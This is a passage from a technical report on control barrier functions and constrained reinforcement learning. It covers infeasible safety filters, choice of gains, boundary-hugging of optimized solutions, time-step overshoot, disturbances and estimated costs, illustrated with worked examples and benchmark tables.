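If h₂ stays non-negative, then v ≤ α₁·d, the speed limit from the example of the point and the wall, so the car can never reach the wall.

The guarantee covers only trajectories that start with both h and h₂ non-negative. In a simulation from *Designing Barrier Functions for Graceful Safety Control* (Moon, Orosz and Fathy, 2026), an object should stay behind a safety line two meters in front of a wall. It starts two meters behind the line, moving towards it at 25 m/s. With α₁ = 4.5, the speed limit at that distance is 9 m/s, so h₂ is negative from the start. The object crosses the line and hits the wall, even though it started in a safe position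 and the simulation put no limit on its acceleration.

Moon and colleagues fix this by combining the two barrier forms. Their condition acts like a zeroing barrier at the safety line, but the required push grows without limit as the object nears the wall. The object stops in time even when it starts only one meter from the wall. But stopping from 25 m/s within one meter takes an average deceleration of about 32 g, so the method works only if the actuators are strong enough.

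When actuators are limited, a high-order barrier can fail even if the system starts in a permitted state. *Safe Stabilizing Linear Feedback* (2026) notes that the construction does not guarantee a set the controller can keep invariant unless the actions are unbounded. For the car, the worst case is v = α₁·d, where the condition requires a deceleration of α₁·v. If maximum braking is 8 m/s² and α₁ = 1, no permitted action satisfies the condition in this case at speeds above 8 m/s.

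Lowering α₁ to 0.4 makes the condition work up to 20 m/s, but the car must then be at least 50 meters from the wall at that speed, twice its stopping distance. At 10 m/s it must be at least 25 meters away, four times its stopping distance. The high-order method is convenient because it starts from a simple h, but here the stopping-distance function lets the car get much closer to the wall.

The method fails for some systems. *A model-free approach to control barrier functions for higher-order systems* (2026) gives an example where the action stops affecting the constraint at certain states, and no choice of gains produces a valid high-order barrier.

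### When the program has no solution

If no permitted action satisfies the condition, the quadratic program has no solution and the filter cannot output an action. Kim therefore distinguishes a candidate barrier, which is any function that describes acceptable states, from a valid barrier, for which someone has checked step 2 under the real actuator limits. A proof that skips this check assumes that a safe controller exists. In Kim's extreme example, such a proof would count an object as safe even though it is touching a wall and moving into it at the speed of light, with a maximum acceleration of 1 m/s².

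*On the Degree of Safety* (Lin, Pasqualetti and Egerstedt, 2026) distinguishes two reasons a program can lack a solution. The infeasibility is intrinsic when no controller could keep the system in the chosen set, as with the car when h = d. It is representational when a controller could do so but h or α is badly chosen.

A bad choice of α can leave the program without a solution even when the state is safe. One example, in its simplest version, is the system ẋ = x(1 − x²) + xu, with u between −¼ and ¼ and a safe set from −1 to 1. The state drifts outward, but the drift fades to zero at the edges, where even a weak action can hold it. With h = 1 − x² and α = ¼, the program has no solution when the distance of x from zero is between about 0.42 and 0.83, because the drift there makes h fall faster than the condition allows. The state is nevertheless in no danger of leaving the set. Raising α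 to ½ removes the problem.

Changing α does not help when the safe set includes states from which no control can prevent a violation. Lin and colleagues simulate a vehicle moving too fast in a corridor, with a high-order barrier based on position alone. When the program becomes infeasible, they double the gain from 4 to 8, which makes it solvable again briefly before the vehicle leaves the corridor. Even full braking from the start would not have kept the vehicle inside. Shrinking the safe set by the stopping distance at each wall fixes the problem.

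They also propose a measure called the invariance authority demand, which is the largest share of the actuators' strength that the system ever needs to stay inside the safe set. If it is above 1, no controller can keep the set invariant. For the car with h = d, it is infinite because no braking force can stop the car instantly at the wall. With the stopping-distance function, it is exactly 1. If a designer computes the stopping distance for half-strength brakes, the safe set is smaller and the demand is ½, which leaves half of the braking force in reserve.

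A state with h = 5 is not necessarily safer than one with h = 1. Lin and colleagues prove that one can change h to any positive values at any finite number of interior states and still have a valid barrier for the same set.

### Several barriers at once

Two barriers can each be valid alone but impossible to satisfy together. Suppose a car must keep its distance from the car in front and another close behind. The front barrier might require an acceleration u ≤ −4 m/s² and the rear barrier u ≥ −2 m/s². The car can meet either limit, but not both at once. Combining all the barriers into one function does not solve this, since Mestres and colleagues note that the merged barrier may shrink the safe set and still leave the program without a solution.

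Recent work offers several ways to prove in advance that a solution exists, with the strongest results for linear systems. When all the constraints limit the same component of the action, as in the example of the two cars, each one sets a lower or upper bound on it. The program is solvable exactly when the largest lower bound is no greater than the smallest upper bound and the interval between them overlaps the actuator's range. *Feasibility and Explicit Safety Filters for Control Barrier Functions in Linear Systems* (Mousavi, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) extends this test to several independent components. For linear systems with linear safety constraints, a whole region of states can then be checked by solving one linear program.

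The same linear program can choose the last gain of each high-order barrier (α₂ in the car example). Raising this gain loosens the condition within the permitted region, except where the quantity it multiplies is zero. The gain has no effect there, so a conflict at such a state will remain whatever gain the designer picks. The method identifies these cases, and the designer then has to change the constraints, the earlier gains or the actuators.

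Other results trade generality against the strength of the guarantee:

- *Compatibility of Multiple Control Barrier Functions for Constrained Nonlinear Systems* (2025) proves that certain sets of barriers are always compatible in nonlinear systems, provided that they constrain the action in independent directions. The proof allows actions of any size, so it does not cover a car with limited brakes.
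- Mousavi, Tan and Ames (2026), in *From Vertices to Convex Hulls*, check the constraints at the corners of a region and extend the result to everything between them. This requires the barrier conditions to be suitably concave or linear across the region.
- *Joint-Feasibility Margin Feedback for Bounded-Input Second-Order Control Barrier Functions* (2026) works while the system is running. At each step, its method computes how close the current constraints are to a conflict under the actuator limits. It then predicts this margin one step ahead for several possible accelerations and uses the predictions to choose the command it passes to the filter. Looking one step ahead can avoid an imminent conflict, but it can't rule out one that is already unavoidable several steps later.

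### Choosing α

The gain α sets when the filter begins to act and how sharply. If the point starts at a distance of 1 from the wall with a proposed speed of 1, the filter begins to act when the distance falls to 1/α, and the strongest deceleration it causes is α times the proposed speed.

| α | Distance at which the filter starts to act | Strongest deceleration | Time until the distance is 0.01 |
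|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 4.61 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 2 | 2.46 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 10 | 1.13 |
| No filter | never | 0 | 0.99 |

With α = 1, the filter slows the point from the start, and the trip takes more than four times as long as without a filter. With α = 10, the trip is only slightly longer, but the point must slow down abruptly near the wall. The car with the stopping-distance function presents the same choice. If its controller proposes a steady 20 m/s, the filter starts braking 65 meters from the wall with α = 0.5 and 29 meters away with α = 5. Braking later saves time but leaves less room for delays and measurement errors.

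Whether raising a gain makes the condition harder or easier to satisfy depends on which gain is raised. Kim warns that a large α makes it harder, because stopping at the last moment takes more force. In the high-order barrier for the car, a larger α₁ has this effect because it permits higher speeds near the wall, and the brakes may then be too weak. A larger α₂ leaves the permitted states unchanged and relaxes the limit on the action, consistent with the result of Mousavi, Cohen and colleagues that raising a gain only loosens the condition. If an ordinary barrier is valid for one α, it stays valid on the safe set for every larger α.

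### Filters that act only at the edge

As α grows, the filter leaves more proposed actions unchanged until the state is very close to the boundary. Some filters are designed to work this way, letting every action through until the system is about to leave an invariant set and then switching to a backup controller.

Hobbs and colleagues give the example of the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System on F-16 fighters. In May 2016, a student pilot lost consciousness in a turn at nearly 9 g, and the jet dived. The system took over, rolled the wings level and pulled up, recovering the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground. Late intervention suits this job because a fighter pilot may have good reason to fly low, and an early correction would be a nuisance.

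A backup controller can also remove the need for a formula for h. At each moment, the computer simulates the backup maneuver from the current state. If the maneuver would avoid every hazard and end somewhere safe, such as a standstill for a car or a holding circle for an airplane, the proposed action can go ahead. Simulating one maneuver is feasible even for complicated systems whose safe set nobody can compute. But the prediction is less reliable for longer maneuvers, and the method counts a state as safe only if this particular maneuver works from it.

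In *Tunable Real-Time Safety Filters via Set-Based Control Barrier Functions*, Wabersich, Berkel and colleagues (2025) turn an invariant set into an adjustable barrier for linear systems with convex constraints. For each state, they compute the factor by which the set must be scaled to put the state exactly on its edge, and define h as 1 minus this factor. If the set is the interval from −10 to 10, a state of 8 has a factor of 0.8, so h = 0.2.

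The filter works in discrete time steps and requires

h(next state) ≥ (1 − q)·h(current state)

for a chosen q between 0 and 1. From the state 8, q = 0.1 lets the system move to at most 8.2 in one step. With q = 1 it can go straight to 10, and the filter acts only at the edge. C3PO applied the same proportional rule to policy updates in the previous section.

Wabersich and colleagues compare their method with the alternatives for this class of systems:

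| Filter | Scales to large systems | Adjustable intervention | Guaranteed return from outside | Work at each step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invariant set alone | yes | no | no | check whether the state is in the set |
| Ordinary control barrier function | no | yes | yes | quadratic program |
| Predictive filter, which plans several steps ahead | yes | indirectly | no | planning problem |
| Barrier built from an invariant set | yes | yes | yes | quadratic program |

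The guaranteed return to the safe set in the last row requires a larger set around it, in which the controller can withstand some disturbance. On an electric motor drive that needs a new action every 150 microseconds, the new filter took at most 28.04 microseconds.

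## How close to the boundary the result ends up

A barrier keeps an optimizer on the permitted side of a limit but does not guarantee any particular distance from it. Barrier methods often end in boundary-hugging, where the solution or the moving system settles at or very near zero slack. How close it gets differs between the final solution, the steps leading to it, and a machine running behind a safety filter.

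### The toy problem under rising pressure

The toy problem is to maximize c·x subject to x ≤ 1. Its multiplier λ equals c, so the central-path formula, slack = η/λ, gives a slack of η/c. In the table, η stays at 0.1 while c increases. The loss is how far the objective falls short of its best value, c.

| c | Slack, logarithmic barrier | Loss | Slack, inverse barrier | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
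| 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| 10 | 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1 |
| 100 | 0.001 | 0.1 | 0.032 | 3.2 |

With the logarithmic barrier, each tenfold rise in pressure cuts the slack to a tenth, so the slack is smallest where the objective would gain most from crossing the limit. The loss stays at 0.1 in every row because it equals λ times the slack, which is η. Choosing η therefore sets how much of the objective is given up for safety. The inverse barrier's slack shrinks more slowly, in inverse proportion to the square root of the pressure, but its loss grows as the pressure rises.

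The slack also depends on the units of the objective. Counting profit in cents instead of dollars multiplies c by 100. With η still at 0.1, the slack drops from 0.1 to 0.001, although the problem is the same.

Lowering η toward zero removes the remaining margin on every constraint with a positive multiplier. The usual definition of an accurate solution requires this. For nonconvex problems, Usmanova and colleagues accept a point as a solution of accuracy ε only if each constraint's multiplier times its slack is at most ε. With ε = 0.01 and a multiplier of 10, the slack can be at most 0.001.

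When the best feasible point lies on the boundary, any method that finds it ends up there, with or without a barrier. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2022) prove a similar result for policies under a cost limit in *On the Robustness of Safe Reinforcement Learning under Observational Perturbations*. They call a problem tempting if some policy earns more reward than the best feasible one, which it can do only by violating the limit. In a tempting problem, the best feasible policy has an expected cost exactly equal to the limit, provided that policies can choose at random between two behaviors.

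A policy that leaves slack below the cost limit cannot be the best, because the robot could use that slack to follow a higher-reward policy some of the time. For example, if the limit is 25, a feasible policy might have a cost of 20 and a more rewarding policy a cost of 100. A robot that follows the more rewarding policy in one episode out of 16, and the feasible policy in the rest, has an expected cost of exactly 25 and earns more reward than one that always follows the feasible policy.

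An optimizer can leave slack in some constraints. For example, when maximizing x subject to x ≤ 1 and 0 ≤ y ≤ 1, all points with x = 1 are equally good, including the two corners where y is also at a limit. The logarithmic barrier gives y = ½ for every η, so only the constraint x ≤ 1 loses its slack.

Milosevic and colleagues prove the corresponding result for C-TRPO, which builds its barrier into the trust region. If several policies are equally good, C-TRPO converges to the one closest to the starting policy in its barrier-weighted distance. That policy meets as few constraints with equality as optimality requires. Even under the theorem's idealized assumptions, a constraint that lowers the achievable reward ends up with no slack.

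### Spending a fixed fraction of the slack

Several methods from earlier sections let each step toward the solution use up at most a fixed fraction w of the remaining slack. LB-SGD sets w to one half, and Usmanova and colleagues note that any fraction strictly between 0 and 1 would work. C3PO uses 5%. The discrete-time filter in the previous section applies the same rule to h, and *Safe Polytope-in-Polytope Motion Planning and Control with Control Barrier Functions* (2026) notes that a smaller fraction keeps the state further from the boundary. A filter with gain α uses up at most a fraction 1 − e^(−αΔt) of h over a time Δt, which for α = 2 per second is about 2% every hundredth of a second.

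Applying the rule k times gives a lower bound on the slack, as in a short proof in *Predictive Control Barrier Functions for Discrete-Time Linear Systems with Unmodeled Delays* (2025):

slack after k steps ≥ (1 − w)ᵏ · starting slack

The right-hand side is positive for every k, so the optimizer never crosses the limit, but the guaranteed slack tends to zero as k grows. The table shows this slack as a share of the starting slack.

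| Fraction w | After 10 steps | After 60 steps | Steps until the guarantee falls below 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 60% | 4.6% | 90 |
| 0.1 | 35% | 0.18% | 44 |
| 0.5 | 0.1% | less than 10⁻¹⁵ % | 7 |

Something other than this rule has to stop the slack from shrinking. In LB-SGD, the barrier term in the objective does this, because at a fixed η its push away from the boundary balances the pull toward it while some slack is left. C3PO has no such term. Its temporary limit recedes as the policy approaches the real limit, which Milosevic and colleagues consider an advantage because a fixed barrier biases the solution. But that bias also keeps the solution away from the boundary, so removing it removes the margin.

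C3PO also enforces the rule less strictly than LB-SGD or a control barrier function. It only penalizes the predicted cost, so an update can break the rule if the prediction is wrong or the penalty is too weak.

C3PO's slow approach to the limit is also meant to keep policies out of poor local optima. The policy is like a balloon rising under a ceiling with a low dome and a high dome. If the balloon rises straight up, it may touch the ceiling beside the low dome and slide into it. If the ceiling repels the balloon from a distance, the balloon drifts towards the more open side and is more likely to reach the high dome. Under a convex ceiling with a single top, touching early does no harm. Small decision problems have this convex form when written as linear programs, but the policy space of a neural network generally does not.

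The evidence for this argument is thin. CPO can go all the way to the limit in one update, yet it ended with more reward than C3PO on five of eight tasks. C3PO ended with more reward on the other three, but on two of them its final cost was well over the limit and higher than CPO's. On the third, PointPush, C3PO reached a reward of 4.5 and CPO 0.7, with large variation in both results. The appendix also shows training curves in which the slow approach does better, but their caption describes them as hand-picked.

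### Final costs against a limit of 25

The average cost at the end of training on those eight tasks directly measures how close trained policies end up to the boundary. The table gives this cost for each method. Milosevic and colleagues trained each method for as long as in their comparison of cost regret. CPPO-PID is a Lagrangian method that adjusts its multiplier using the size, history and trend of the violation, which is meant to reduce oscillation.

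| Task | C3PO | C-TRPO | CPO | PPO-Lag | CPPO-PID |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 15.0 | 13.2 | 25.1 | 28.9 | 26.2 |
| HalfCheetah | 13.3 | 12.1 | 23.1 | 23.2 | 26.5 |
| Humanoid | 1.2 | 12.2 | 16.2 | 12.7 | 20.3 |
| Hopper | 9.9 | 17.7 | 25.7 | 38.8 | 18.6 |
| CarButton | 53.4 | 34.0 | 33.5 | 39.2 | 23.8 |
| PointGoal | 37.9 | 23.3 | 28.2 | 22.5 | 21.8 |
| RacecarCircle | 5.0 | 20.2 | 23.1 | 31.7 | 33.3 |
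| PointPush | 20.2 | 25.3 | 28.9 | 18.2 | 22.8 |

PPO without any constraint ended with costs between 43 and 976, exceeding the limit of 25 on every task. CPO ended near the limit most often, finishing within four units above or below it on six of the eight tasks. CPPO-PID did so on five tasks, PPO-Lag on three, C-TRPO on two and C3PO on none. CPO's constraint has no effect on an update until the policy is near the limit, and by then noisy cost estimates can easily push it over. CPO finished above the limit on five tasks, compared with two each for C3PO and C-TRPO.

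C3PO's results are the most uneven. On five tasks it stopped at least ten units below the limit, although its rule sets no margin of that size. Noisy cost estimates may have triggered the penalty too early, or training may have ended before the policy had reached the limit. On CarButton and PointGoal it finished far above the limit and earned the highest reward of the five methods. These two results contradict the paper's introduction, which describes C3PO as strictly feasible during training and reliably feasible at the end.

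CPPO-PID was the only one of the five to stay within the limit on CarButton, but its reward was −1.2, so it had not learned the task. An average within the limit can also include violations. PPO-Lag's mean cost on Humanoid was 12.7 with a standard deviation of 31.0. Since costs cannot be negative, a standard deviation that large means some results were far above 25.

### A filtered system approaches the wall

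A safety filter does not push the system away from the boundary. In the previous section's example of a point moving towards a wall, the distance tends to zero for every α as long as the controller keeps commanding forward motion. With α = 2, it is 0.00002 five seconds after the filter starts to act. A smaller α only slows the approach. The point stays away from the wall only if the controller's target lies short of it.

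### Unwanted resting points on the boundary

A system can also come to rest at the boundary when its target is somewhere else. In *Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters*, Mestres, Chen and colleagues (2025) study controllers that would reach a target from every starting state without a filter. Adding the filter can create new resting points, called undesired equilibria, all exactly on the boundary.

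At a resting point the state does not change, so ḣ = 0. The filter must be active there, because the original controller would have kept the system moving. An active filter changes the action just enough to make ḣ = −α·h. Both equations can hold only if h = 0. Mestres and colleagues also show that changing α, or using a different formula for h with the same safe set, does not move these points.

For example, suppose a point in the plane heads straight for the origin, and a disc-shaped obstacle of radius 1 is centered at (3, 0). If the point starts at (5, 0), it meets the disc's edge at (4, 0), where the proposed velocity points directly at the disc's center. The filter removes the part of the velocity that leads into the obstacle, which here is all of it, so the point stays there. If the point starts slightly above or below the x-axis, some sideways motion remains, and it slides around the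 disc to the origin.

The resting point in this example is a saddle, so the system converges to it only from exceptional starting states. Other resting points are stable, and the system converges to them from every nearby state. For a single bounded obstacle in the plane, Mestres and colleagues prove that the number of unwanted resting points is odd, assuming that each is either stable or a saddle, so there is always at least one. If there are three, one is stable.

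They also give an obstacle for which stable resting points exist whatever stabilizing controller the designer uses. In another example, every point on a stretch of boundary one unit long is a resting point. In three dimensions, the system may never come to rest. They find a trajectory that circles forever on the surface of a ball of radius 1, on the side facing away from the target. A designer who tests only whether h stays non-negative would miss all these failures.

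### When h stays safe and another variable diverges

Staying away from the boundary is not enough either, because h may leave out variables that matter. Choi, Tomlin and colleagues (2025), in *When are safety filters safe?*, give an example with three variables and one action u:

ẋ₁ = x₂, ẋ₂ = u, ẋ₃ = 3x₁ + x₂ + a·x₃

The constraint is x₁ ≥ 0. The filter is a high-order barrier with gains 2 and 3, which keeps both x₁ and 2x₁ + x₂ non-negative. The controller affects x₃ only through their sum, 3x₁ + x₂, so with the filter in place it can push x₃ up but never down.

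If a = −1, this does no harm, because x₃ decays by itself and the whole system settles at its target. If a = 1, x₃ grows by itself, and the controller has to push it down to stabilize the system. Once x₃ is positive, the filter prevents this, and x₃ grows at least as fast as eᵗ. Starting from 0.1, it passes 100 within seven units of time, while x₁ satisfies its constraint throughout.

In the simulation with a = 1, the controller without the filter stabilized the system and kept x₁ non-negative. The filter intervened because x₁ was falling faster than the barrier condition allowed, and this intervention caused the failure.

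In control theory, a system whose controller holds some output at zero is called minimum-phase if its remaining variables settle down. Choi and colleagues adapt this to barriers, where h only has to stay non-negative. Their minimum-phase condition holds if pushes in the direction the filter allows can stabilize the remaining variables. In a linear system with a single action, such pushes can do this only if those variables are stable by themselves, as with a = −1.

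Nonlinear systems offer more ways to fix such problems. Choi and colleagues simulated a cart balancing a pole that may lean at most 60 degrees. An ordinary filter kept the pole within this limit but let the cart drift away. They then designed a control law that also stabilizes the cart. The barrier variables must respond quickly enough for this law to work, so the cart still drifted when both gains were 2, but not when both were 10.

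A second actuator also helps. In the three-variable example with a = 1, Choi and colleagues add an action that affects x₃ directly, and a stability condition in the filter's program then keeps x₃ bounded. All of this analysis assumes that actuators have unlimited strength. Real actuators have limited strength, so the stability condition may conflict with the barrier condition.

### Why a thin margin matters

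A margin absorbs errors up to its own size. In the toy problem with η = 0.1, an error of 0.002 in x can't violate the constraint at c = 1, where the slack is 0.1, but it can at c = 100, where the slack is 0.001. A thin margin is also harder to verify, because distinguishing a slack of 0.001 from zero takes about 10,000 times as many noisy measurements as distinguishing a slack of 0.1.

Liu and colleagues tested how small errors affect trained policies. They used PPO-Lag, with the multiplier control from CPPO-PID, to train simulated robots on two kinds of task. In the Run tasks, robots earn reward for running fast between two boundaries and incur costs for crossing them or exceeding a speed limit. In the Circle tasks, they earn reward for running around a large circle but must stay inside a smaller safe region.

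An attacker then shifted each number in the robot's observations by at most 0.05 for the cars and 0.025 for the other robots, without changing the robot's true state. In the table, the attacker chose the shifts that maximize the robot's reward. The last two columns are for policies that Liu and colleagues trained against a different attacker, which tried to maximize the cost.

| Task | Reward, no attack | Cost, no attack | Cost under attack | Reward after robust training, no attack | Cost after robust training, under attack |
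|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car-Run | 561 | 0.2 | 184 | 506 | 0.0 |
| Drone-Run | 346 | 0.0 | 79 | 263 | 13.5 |
| Ant-Run | 703 | 1.3 | 121 | 615 | 5.3 |
| Car-Circle | 447 | 1.3 | 89 | 270 | 9.0 |
| Drone-Circle | 707 | 4.6 | 20 | 310 | 11.2 |
| Ant-Circle | 187 | 4.5 | 81 | 122 | 9.0 |

An attack designed to increase reward causes violations when the policy is already nearly optimal, because any policy that earns more than the best feasible one must violate the limit. On Car-Run, the attack raised the cost from almost zero to 184, but an operator who watched only the reward would have seen an 11% improvement.

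These policies had almost no cost before the attack, but they could still have been close to the boundary. The cost measures only violations, so a car at 99% of the speed limit has zero cost, just like a parked one. A policy can therefore have a low expected cost with speeds and positions right at the edge. That probably explains much of the fragility on the Run tasks.

These attacks show close to the worst a small error can do, because the attacker uses the policy's own network and learned estimates of future reward. Random shifts of the same size raised the cost far less on most tasks, so ordinary sensor noise should usually do less damage.

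Liu and colleagues also derive a bound on the extra expected cost from disturbing a single observation:

2Lε·C·(p + γ/(1 − γ))

Here L measures how sharply the policy's actions change with its observations, ε is the size of the disturbance, C is the largest possible cost per step, γ is the discount factor, and p is the highest probability that any action leads straight into an unsafe state. Liu and colleagues take the term p as a reason to keep a safe distance from such states. With γ = 0.99, however, the other term in the brackets is 99, while p is at most 1. Reducing p by keeping a safe distance therefore lowers the bound by at most 1%, whereas halving L halves it. The bound may be loose, so distance could matter more in practice, but the formula gives a much stronger reason to train policies with a small L than to keep them far from unsafe states.

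### Keeping a margin, and what it costs

The simplest remedy is to tighten the limit. Moving the limit in the toy problem from 1 to 0.9 leaves a slack of at least 0.1 against the real limit, however strong the pressure is. The loss is then 0.1 at c = 1 and 10 at c = 100, plus whatever the solver's own barrier adds.

A fixed η keeps the loss in the objective constant and lets the distance from the boundary vary. To get a slack of 0.1 at c = 100 from the barrier alone, η would have to be 10, and the loss would also be 10. Whether the margin comes from the barrier or from a tighter limit, the loss is the margin's width times the multiplier (exactly in this problem, and approximately for small margins in others). Tightening the limit fixes the distance, so it makes more sense for someone who knows how large the errors can be, while a fixed η suits someone who knows only how much loss they can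 accept.

Experiments make it easy to overestimate how much reward an optimizer loses by keeping a margin. Most of P3O's loss of reward on RacecarCircle, for example, must have a cause other than its wide margin. P3O finished with a cost of 13.1 and a reward of 0.9, while C3PO kept an even wider margin, with a cost of 5.0, and earned a reward of 25.9.

Tail-risk constraints limit the average cost of the worst episodes, for example the worst tenth, instead of the average over all episodes. With a limit of 25, this rules out the earlier example of a policy with a cost of 250 in every tenth episode. If costs follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 5, the worst tenth average about 8.8 above the mean, so the mean has to stay below 16.2. This lowers the reward, and it makes estimates noisier because only one episode in ten counts towards the constraint. The best policy may still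 have a worst-tenth average of exactly 25. Milosevic and colleagues leave risk-sensitive versions of C-TRPO to future work.

Liu and colleagues found that robust training lowered the cost under attack on all six of their tasks but reduced the reward by 10% to 56%. The method also requires attacking the robot while collecting training data, which is resource-intensive, and they warn that it might be unstable on complex problems.

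For a safety filter, the designer can tighten the limit by replacing h with h − m, where m is the desired margin. The point in the wall example then approaches a line at distance m from the wall. The designer has to check again that the actuators can keep the system inside the smaller set. Unwanted resting points can still occur, but they lie on the boundary of the smaller set, away from the real limit.

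## When the barrier is only approximate

The examples so far mostly used exact barriers. In practice, a controller updates its action only at intervals, its model of the system is slightly wrong, and a training program has to estimate a policy's cost. Some designers also soften a barrier so that it stays finite at the boundary. In all these cases, designers know the barrier's formula, so they can often calculate how large a violation to expect and what would prevent it.

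### Time steps

The filter condition ḣ ≥ −α·h assumes that the controller recomputes its action continuously, as *Control Barrier Functions for Sampled-Data Systems with Input Delays* (2020) points out. A real controller measures the state, chooses an action and holds it for a time Δ. In the example of a point approaching a wall, h is the distance to the wall and the filter allows a speed of α·h. Over one step, h falls by αhΔ, so

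h_new = (1 − αΔ)·h

With α = 2 and Δ = 0.1, the factor is 0.8 and the point never reaches the wall. With Δ = 0.6, the factor is −0.2, so a point at h = 0.5 ends the step 0.1 beyond the wall. The filter then sends it back, and the next values of h are 0.02 and −0.004. If αΔ is greater than 2, each overshoot is larger than the last until the proposed speed limits it.

The point stays on the right side of the boundary if the step length Δ satisfies αΔ ≤ 1. With a longer step and a proposed speed of v, it can overshoot the boundary by at most v(Δ − 1/α). If each action takes effect one step late, αΔ must be at most ¼, so for α = 2 the longest safe step drops from 0.5 to 0.125 seconds.

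Gradient descent on a logarithmic barrier has the same problem. In the toy problem (maximize x subject to x ≤ 1) with η = 0.01 and a fixed step size of 0.05, one step from a slack of 0.02 leads to a slack of −0.005. Usmanova and colleagues note that the standard analysis of predefined step sizes does not apply because the barrier's gradient has no upper bound. LB-SGD avoids the overshoot by using at most half the slack per step.

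A small αΔ is enough for the wall because ḣ stays constant as long as the speed does. With a curved boundary, ḣ can change during a step. Suppose a point must stay inside a disc of radius 1, with h = 1 − x² − y², and is moving along the edge at speed 1. Then h and ḣ are both zero, so the condition holds for every α. But the point travels in a straight line until the next update, so after 0.1 seconds it is 0.005 outside the disc. Halving the time step cuts this overshoot to about a quarter.

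Breeden, Garg and Panagou (2021), in *Control Barrier Functions in Sampled-Data Systems*, add a buffer to the condition to prevent this. Let M be the fastest rate at which ḣ can fall. In this report's sign convention, their condition at each sample is

ḣ ≥ −α·h + ½MΔ, with αΔ ≤ 1

At a time t into the step, h is then at least (1 − αt)·h₀ + ½Mt(Δ − t), where h₀ is its value at the start. Neither term can be negative before the step ends, so the system is also safe between samples. In the disc example, M is 2, and a point on the edge must move inward at 0.05 or more. At 0.05, it is exactly back on the edge after 0.1 seconds.

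The buffer keeps the system away from part of the safe set. With the largest permitted α, this lost margin is ½MΔ², so a step ten times shorter makes it a hundred times smaller. Earlier methods required the continuous-time condition to hold at every instant between samples, which takes a larger buffer. The table compares the smallest margins, in units of h, for one such method and the new one. The simulated systems are a vehicle steering around an obstacle of radius 10 and a spacecraft turning an instrument while keeping it pointed away from the sun.

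| Time step | Vehicle, earlier method | Vehicle, new method | Spacecraft, earlier method | Spacecraft, new method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.2 × 10⁴² | 0.013 | 9.8 | 0.013 |
| 0.01 | 420 | 0.00013 | 0.23 | 0.00013 |
| 0.001 | 0.010 | 0.0000013 | 0.021 | 0.0000013 |

The earlier method's margin contains an exponential of the time step, which is why the first entry is so extreme. With a time step of 0.1, the new method also steered the vehicle through a corridor 0.3 units wide, whereas the best of the other methods made the vehicle stop.

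The actuators need some strength in reserve to satisfy the buffered condition. Breeden and colleagues prove that a solution exists for short enough steps if, at the boundary, some action can always make h rise at a rate of at least m > 0. The step can be at most 2m/M, and αΔ is also limited. A car has no such reserve if its stopping-distance function assumes full braking, but it has some while moving if the function assumes weaker brakes than it really has.

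Another approach is to predict h at the end of the step instead of using its derivative. *Zero-Order Control Barrier Functions for Sampled-Data Systems* (2024) limits how far h may fall from one sample to the next and adds a buffer to cover changes in h between samples. A filter that simulates a backup maneuver must also hold each simulated action for as long as the real controller would.

### Disturbances and model error

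Suppose wind pushes the point towards the wall at a speed of up to δ, and the filter's model leaves the wind out. The filter then ensures only that

ḣ ≥ −α·h − δ

The right-hand side is zero at h = −δ/α, so h cannot fall below that value. With δ = 0.1 and α = 2, the largest violation is 0.05. If the wind is constant and the filter starts to act at h = 0.5, the point crosses the limit after 1.2 seconds and then approaches a position 0.05 beyond it.

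Control theorists call this property input-to-state safety. The system may leave the safe set, but only by an amount that shrinks to zero as the disturbance does. *Sample-and-Hold Safety with Control Barrier Functions* (2023) proves a similar result for time steps by treating the difference between the action held during each step and a continuously updated one as the disturbance. Sampling often enough keeps this difference so small that h never falls below zero by more than a chosen tolerance, however small.

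The proof requires that a point with slightly negative h be only slightly outside the set. Whether this holds depends on how the designer writes h. With h = (1 − x)³, a value of −0.001 means the point is 0.1 past the boundary.

A robust barrier function builds the disturbance into the condition:

ḣ ≥ −α·h + δ

Here ḣ is the rate that the model predicts. Even if the wind reduces this rate by δ, the true rate satisfies the original condition and h stays non-negative. (If h has a slope other than 1, δ must be multiplied by that slope.) The drawback is that when there is no wind, the point now stops δ/α short of the wall, which is 0.05 here. If the wind is stronger than the designer assumed, only the excess causes a violation. With a true δ of 0.3 and an assumed δ of 0.1, the point can end up 0.1 past the wall.

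Raising α to 10 would reduce the original violation from 0.05 to 0.01. But αΔ should not exceed 1, so raising α can reduce the violation no further than δΔ, the distance the wind pushes the point in one step.

All this assumes that the actuators can do what the condition requires outside the safe set. When the car is 25 meters from the wall at 20 m/s, its stopping-distance function, which assumes braking at 8 m/s², gives h = 0, and the filter commands full braking. If the road is wet and the brakes deliver only 6 m/s², the car needs 33 meters to stop and hits the wall at 10 m/s. Changing α makes no difference because the filter cannot command more than full braking. The designer has to compute h using the weakest braking the car might have.

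Hobbs and colleagues warn that guarantees derived from a model are invalid when the real system differs significantly from it. One remedy they describe is a nondeterministic model, which gives a range of possible behavior instead of a single prediction. A robust barrier must then hold for the worst case in that range.

The zeroing form still works after a violation, whereas a logarithm is undefined. Ames and colleagues prove that the safe set is asymptotically stable under the zeroing condition, so a system that starts slightly outside the set converges back to it. If the wind stops when h is −0.05 and α = 2, the violation shrinks to 0.007 within a second.

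The wind also carries the point across the boundary when the barrier is reciprocal or logarithmic, even though the barrier's value is infinite there. With B = 1/h, the filter only slows the point's own motion to zero at the boundary and does not counteract the wind.

### Estimated costs

In policy optimization, the training program estimates the slack from a finite number of episodes. Suppose the cost limit is 25 and costs vary between episodes with a standard deviation of 20. An average over 100 episodes then has a standard error of 2, so a policy with a true cost of 27 will appear feasible about one time in six. Predicting the effect of the next update adds another error, and CPO's bound on the resulting violation is loose.

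Once the estimated cost exceeds the limit, the slack V is negative and its logarithm is undefined. A program that evaluates the logarithm directly usually gets an invalid number and stops learning. A program that uses only the gradient formula can keep running and make the violation worse. In the version that Ni and Kamgarpour use, the barrier contributes η∇V/V to the update. With η = 0.05 and V = −0.5, this term is −0.1·∇V, which pushes the slack further below zero. The push weakens as the violation grows, but its direction stays the same.

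This is why C-TRPO needs its recovery steps, which minimize the cost until it falls below 80% of the limit. Using different thresholds to start and stop recovery is called hysteresis, and thermostats use it to avoid constantly switching on and off.

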